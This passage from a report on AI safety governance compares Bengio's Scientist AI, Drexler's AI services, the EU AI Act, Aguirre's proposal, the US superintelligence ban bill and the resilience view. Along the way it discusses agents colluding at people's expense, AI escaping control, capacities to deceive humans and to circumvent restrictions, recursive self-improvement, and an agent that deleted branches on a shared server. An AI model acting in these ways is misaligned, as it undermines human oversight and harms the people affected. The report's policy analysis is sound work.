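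Bengio also argues that the new design need not cost more than current ones and might be more capable. In the same interview, with 80,000 Hours, he said it requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. The change is larger than this suggests, because the 2026 paper rules out starting from an existing language model, except in experiments. Anyone who wanted the full guarantees would have to repeat the most expensive part of training.

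LawZero is small for such a task. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that it began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, some of it from Tallinn. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) described as essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. LawZero was thus still testing components when its competitors' agents were already doing hours of paid work. Critics whom Wiblin mentions doubt that it can catch up in time. The guardrail could matter sooner than the full system, because a company could add one to an agent it already sells.

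### Narrow agents and collusion

Scientist AI is designed to have general knowledge but no goals. A developer could instead build an agent that pursues goals but knows about only one subject. Bengio and colleagues consider such an agent reasonably safe if its abilities and permitted actions are limited enough, and give self-driving cars and robots that run drug experiments as examples. They doubt that a system with such specialised knowledge could escape human control.

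They also suggest a way to make narrow systems more capable. A general but goal-free AI could generate training examples in one field, and developers could train a specialist system on them. That system might become superhuman in chemistry without learning about persuasion or hacking.

Their main reservation is collusion. Two agents may cooperate at people's expense, without being programmed to, if doing so brings each closer to its goals. For example, an agent good at breaking into computers and another good at persuading people would together have abilities that their developers had deliberately kept apart. A narrow agent might also find a way to build a more capable version of itself. For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues still regard AI with no agency as the safest kind.

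Such collusion is hard to imagine between today's narrow systems. A driverless car has no concept of another program as a possible partner. The risk would grow if developers gave specialised jobs to agents built on general language models, as they already do in programming. The argument that narrow agents are safe doesn't apply to these agents, since only their assignments are narrow.

### Drexler's many services

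Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way to get advanced abilities without a single powerful agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) calls it Comprehensive AI Services. People would get superhuman help from many separate systems, each with a bounded task. To build a bridge, for example, they might use one service to propose designs, another to test them against storms and a third to estimate the cost. A set of services would also develop new AI, so rapid progress would not require an AI that improves itself.

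Drexler's services can pursue goals, which Scientist AI's Predictor must not do. A service can search hard for the cheapest safe bridge, because its task ends when it delivers a design. Safety comes from limits on each task and from people's ability to compare and check the results. Drexler's approach is closer than Scientist AI to how companies use AI today, and it doesn't depend on a new training method.

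The main objection is that the services won't stay separate. Someone has to pass work from one service to the next, and a single agent that did all of it would be faster and could use what it learned along the way. Customers would prefer the agent, as many programmers have. Even if no one built such an agent, the services together might behave like one, so limiting each service wouldn't necessarily limit what the whole collection can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

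Drexler has since made clear that he never meant to dismiss the danger from agents. In a later essay, he writes that under his model, dangerous superintelligent agents would be fairly easy to create and perhaps impossible to avoid. He now describes the alternative as an "open agency", in which some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose which to carry out. It is meant to give people powerful abilities that they can inspect and manage, and that they can use to deal with any dangerous agents others build.

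## Laws and proposed laws that separate tools from agents

Developers are free to choose or ignore the designs that Bengio and Drexler describe. A law could require such designs, but only if it defines the permitted systems clearly enough for a regulator or court to recognise them. The European Union has such a law in force, Anthony Aguirre has published a detailed proposal, and two American lawmakers have introduced a bill. None of the three draws the line exactly between systems that advise and systems that act.

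### Europe's rules for uses and for models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Its definition of an AI system covers software that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it applies to tools and agents alike. A developer's duties depend mainly on what the system is for or, for a general-purpose model, on how capable the model is.

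The rules on use are strictest for "high-risk" systems, which the Act sets out in two lists. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, gives hiring tools, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples from the list of stand-alone systems. The other list covers AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery and lifts. The developer of a high-risk system must:

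- look for risks throughout the product's life and reduce them;
- use training data that represent the people and places the system will serve;
- keep technical documents and make the system record its own operation;
- tell buyers how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail;
- design it so that people can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it.

The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, and watch for problems. The Act names automation bias and requires developers to help supervisors stay aware of it. This protection is modest, since a language model's errors still misled the trained doctors in the trial that Sánchez reviews.

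The Act comes closest to separating tools from agents in an exemption from its high-risk duties. A system on the stand-alone list can qualify if it only does a narrow procedural task, prepares for a person's assessment or improves work that a person has finished, and doesn't materially influence the decision. A program that sorts loan applications by date would qualify, but one that recommends which loans to refuse would not, even if a bank employee makes every decision. The high-risk duties therefore still apply to most of what this report calls Tool AI.

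Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also run tests that include deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and may consider, among other criteria, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists loss of control among the risks that developers of systemic-risk models should assess.

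The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models released before then | 2 August 2027 |
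| Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties, AI built into products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to the wish to have technical standards ready before companies must comply. The duties on general-purpose models already apply, but the delay gives narrow systems in hospitals and banks another year or more, even though narrow systems have the longer record of accidents. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also banned more uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

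### A sepsis alarm and a coding agent under the Act

A sepsis alarm sold in Europe would normally be high-risk, even if it only advises, because EU law treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device and the alarm would need approval from an outside body. The high-risk duties would apply from August 2028, or from December 2027 if a hospital used the alarm to decide which emergency patients to see first, because the stand-alone list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage. The Omnibus also created a relief mechanism for particular sectors, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and this might reduce the duties for medical devices.

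The duties match the failures of Epic's first model fairly well. A developer that had to examine its training data for bias and gaps would have had a reason to notice that the model was learning from doctors' suspicions. But the Act doesn't clearly require each hospital to test an alarm on its own patients, which is how Michigan found the problem. The Act might not cover the first version at all, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines mention logistic regression among established methods that can fall outside the definition of AI. Version 2, which combines decision trees, would be harder to exclude, although a doctor who sees the alert has the same decision to make with either version.

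A coding agent is on neither high-risk list. Its developer must tell people that they are dealing with an AI and must mark generated content in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the marking rule applies from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for those already on sale. The marking rule covers text, but whether that includes program code is debatable. The heavier duties fall on the developer of the language model inside the agent, which in a leading product was very probably trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

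If an employer used the same agent to rank job applicants, that would be a high-risk use, and the employer would take on the developer's duties for it. Switching the agent from asking permission to working unattended does not change how the law treats it or the programmer who does so. The agent that deleted branches on a shared server would be regulated no more tightly than a chatbot that printed the command to delete them.

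This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, borrowers and job applicants, since the harm to them depends on what a system decides or influences. It is poorly suited to risks that come from a system taking action. The duties on models do cover those risks, but they apply only to the model, and the permissions a customer gives an agent can matter as much.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, would make autonomy part of the legal test. *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit systems that are at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent until developers can guarantee that they are secure. Aguirre calls the systems he would permit Tool AI, but he uses the term loosely. He would allow a driverless car because it is narrow, even though it acts without anyone's approval.

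Keep the Future Human proposes four measures: tracking the computing power used for AI, capping it, changing liability law, and setting safety standards that rise with risk. The caps are 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. A computer running at the speed cap would take about 116 days to reach the training cap. It would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, making it large enough that a government could hope to find it.

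The main reason for capping computation is that it is easier to measure than autonomy. However, it is only loosely related to danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after a little over four years a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model with abilities that originally required 10²⁷. A useful cap would therefore have to keep falling.

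Below the cap, the rules depend on how many strong properties a system has. A system with one might need a safety case before release, depending on its use. A system with two would also need registration and independent audits. A system with all three would need government approval before training began.

Liability would push in the same direction. A company whose system combined all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning that a victim could claim damages without proving that the company had been careless. Liability would also be joint, so the victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Safe harbours would return a company to the ordinary rules, under which a victim usually has to prove fault. They would cover systems that are:

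- weak, meaning less able than a human expert at the intended task;
- narrow, with a fixed range of tasks;
- passive, meaning barely able to act or do a job of several steps without direct human control, even after modest modification;
- well below the computation caps;
- or demonstrably safe and controllable.

A coding agent might look passive in the mode that asks permission for each command, but a user can easily turn the prompts off. Under the condition about modification in Aguirre's definition, that mode would not make the agent count as passive. The agent would probably count as general too, because its language model can do far more than programming, though a lawyer for the company could still argue that the product has one job.

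It is harder to tell whether the passive safe harbour would cover Scientist AI. The Predictor would be intelligent and general but would only answer questions, so it seems to qualify. But anyone could attach a loop like Tallinn's master program. If writing that loop counts as a "modest modification", Scientist AI would lose its protection, even though it is the design that goes furthest toward removing goals. A court could avoid this by counting only modifications that the developer makes easy, but then a company could sell the Predictor and leave someone else to sell the loop. The computation cap would apply to Scientist AI in any case, because it limits every system, including passive ones.

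Aguirre accepts that tools are risky but claims that society can govern their risks with the methods it uses for other powerful technologies, such as testing, standards and liability. The record of narrow systems partly supports this. Waymo could recall a faulty update, researchers could check a sepsis alarm against patients' records, and ordinary safety rules could have caught Uber's worst omissions.

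Biological design tools are a harder case for the claim. They are narrow and passive, so they would qualify for two safe harbours, yet in NTI's scenario a group uses them to start a pandemic. Liability would help little in that case, since no company could pay for the damage and the attackers would not care about being sued. Governments control other dangerous technologies by restricting materials and equipment, and screening DNA orders is one such control. The claim is therefore plausible for these tools if controls on the later steps work, but a rule based only on autonomy, generality and intelligence would not provide those controls.

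The proposal would also make the most commercially attractive combination the most expensive to sell. Companies have moved toward agents because customers wanted them, and strict liability is one of the few measures that would discourage this move without requiring a regulator to inspect each product.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The act would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain warning signs, and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

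*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), used broader wording that would have covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

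The second ban concerns what the bill calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe these among them:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development;
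- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

One of these is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed it, even for internal use.

The pause would apply immediately to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, which is also the threshold for the EU's heavier duties. Stan explains that it would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases. He also notes that several employees of AI companies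 support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they warned that present models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

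The objection is largely right about the wording. The sponsors may want the law to cover the leading laboratories' current models, but the pause is supposed to be temporary. If the best present systems already have a forbidden trait, they would still be illegal after the pause ended, and the new department would have few advanced systems left to charter. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder intention, with the agency supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction only of superintelligence. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. The drafters could make clear that a company may keep a system once it has removed the trait.

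Whether the ban covers coding agents depends partly on what "automate" means. OpenAI's agents complete many of the research tasks that staff delegate to them, but people still set the priorities and judge the results, so a company could argue that the process of research is not yet automated. A prosecutor could answer that the agents greatly accelerate research, which is enough for the ban to apply. Because the ban covers possession, it could also apply to someone who uses the same agent, with the same capacity, to write a recipe website.

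A protein design tool displays a listed trait if it helps someone design a biological weapon, and the demonstration by Urbina's team suggests that some drug-discovery software would qualify by helping someone design a chemical weapon. Yet a program that scores molecules is very unlikely to lead to superintelligence. A court might decide that the general phrase limits the list, which would make the tool legal. It might instead decide that the list explains the phrase, and then a law aimed at superhuman machines would ban a narrow tool that only displays results.

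The first definition of superintelligence does not refer to action either. A Scientist AI that predicted better than people in most fields would be illegal, even if it had no goals and only answered questions. The second definition is closer to describing an agent, because it requires the system to be able to carry out its plan.

The table applies each set of rules to these systems, on the assumption that the coding agent can work unattended and the Scientist AI has surpassed people in most fields.

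| System | EU AI Act | Aguirre's proposal | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | High-risk, as a medical device | Ordinary liability | Legal |
| Coding agent | Few duties on the agent, heavier ones on its model | Strict liability, and approval before training | Probably illegal |
| Protein design tool | Usually outside both sets of duties | Ordinary liability | Unclear |
| Scientist AI | Heavier duties on the model | Unclear; illegal above the computation cap | Illegal |

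European law regulates the sepsis alarm more strictly than the other laws do, but it barely regulates the protein tool. The American bill might ban the protein tool, but it would not help a patient whose sepsis alarm fails to go off.

### Resilience instead of a ban

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should ban any type of AI system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They treat inventing a method, building products with it, and deciding to use those products as separate stages. Each stage takes time, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

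"AI as Normal Technology" treats AI, including quite autonomous systems, as a tool that people can and should control. People can do this by approving each action, but also by auditing a system, limiting its permissions or building in automatic cut-offs like those that might have stopped Knight Capital's trades. The paper predicts that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work.

For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from failures. Against misuse, they would put many defences outside the AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank may have the context to stop the fraud. These defences work whichever model the fraudster used.

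Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures could do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, for instance, would concentrate power in them, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everybody. This is a fair objection to the American bill's charters but a weaker one to Aguirre's safe harbours, which would leave smaller and narrower systems under ordinary law.

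Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now expect AI capabilities to keep improving rapidly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations, more than the models, will determine how fast society changes. They want governments to reform institutions, and consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

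Critics reply that institutions may not have that long. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* makes a more substantive argument. AI systems that can do research can be copied, so a laboratory could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These would help build better systems, and years of progress might take months. By August 2026, Anthropic's systems were doing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

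The Tempe crash suggests that institutions learn slowly. The NTSB took about 20 months to publish its findings on that one crash. If AI progress became ten times faster, two months would bring as much change as 20 months do now, and investigators would be explaining the failures of systems that nobody used any more. The EU adopted its duties on high-risk systems in 2024 and will not apply them before the end of 2027.

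Resilience also assumes that someone can still recover. A hospital can replace a bad alarm, and a stock exchange can survive a bad morning of trading. But a society may not get the chance to learn from its first serious loss of control over AI. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have urged governments to act before automated research sets off an acceleration in AI development.

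That is a good argument for preparing in advance, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration will happen or that a ban would come sooner than institutional reform. The American bill has little prospect of passing soon. Narayanan also disputes how much the automation figures mean. He points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and the benefit to their customers remains unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI. He considers this bottleneck useful because it gives people regular chances to notice a problem and intervene.

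He makes an exception for closed-loop research, in which AI builds its successors without people involved. He considers this a more important and practical target for regulation than computation thresholds or superintelligence. Casar has moved toward a similar position. In November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican votes.

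Such a law would regulate how AI is built, so a company could sell either tools or agents as long as people kept control of how it made the next model. But the law would need its own definition. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. A laboratory could pass a simple test by having people approve each new model, even if they read as little as the testers who approved dangerous commands after 50 prompts.
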